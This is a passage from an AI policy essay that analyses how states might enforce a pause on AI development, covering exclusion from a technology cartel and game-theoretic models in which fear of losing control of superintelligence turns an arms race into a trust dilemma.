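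A member that cheated would risk losing access to markets and technology. Vaynman and Volpe give some evidence that such exclusion matters to companies. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, kept sensitive technology from India until the group granted India an exemption in 2008.

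Exclusion is safer than sabotage and easy to reverse, but it works best against those who need the cartel's members more than the members need them. It would put little pressure on the United States or China, which could each build most of what the cartel withheld. It also wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful civilian model, so it would not really enforce a halt. It would mainly make later agreements easier to check.

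### When both sides fear losing control

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a secret advance may not benefit the state that makes it, contrary to the assumption so far. They describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, a government believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control of a superintelligence and a 10% chance of a failure that threatens human survival.

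Suppose the points in the earlier example now stand for the final result of a single choice, with 5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for waiting while the other races. Suppose also that any race has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control, in which case both countries lose 20 points and whatever they had won. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 for joint restraint, so a government would no longer want to cheat even if nobody could catch it.

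A government would still race if it expected its rival to. On these figures, restraint is the better choice only if the government is at least 64% sure that its rival will hold back too. Inspections would then serve mainly to reassure each side, which is easier than deterring a government that wants to cheat, and they could reveal fewer secrets.

The argument depends on how much danger each government sees. If the chance of losing control is 1% instead of 10%, racing alone is worth about 4.8 points, which makes it tempting again. Under the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who cut corners on safety do better than two careful ones until the risk of disaster passes about 13%. With those payoffs, a government that put the risk at 5% would have no reason to want a halt.

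A government that greatly fears disaster has a different problem, which is that it could not credibly threaten to resume development, because it would restrain itself whatever its rival did. Suppose that two states racing are about twice as dangerous as one, so that a mutual race carries a 19% chance of disaster. Such a government would then lose 2 points on average by waiting while its rival races, and 3 by joining in.

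Gan finds the same effect under the AI Futures Project's view of the risks, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of inspection can deter a breach. The threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and growing computing power still ends the agreement by month 10.4.

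Fear of losing control of AI can sustain a halt if both governments feel it. If only one does, the other can break the halt and expect no response. A government that fears AI should share its evidence of the danger with its rival, even if that reveals some of its secrets, because its threats will have little effect until the rival is afraid too.
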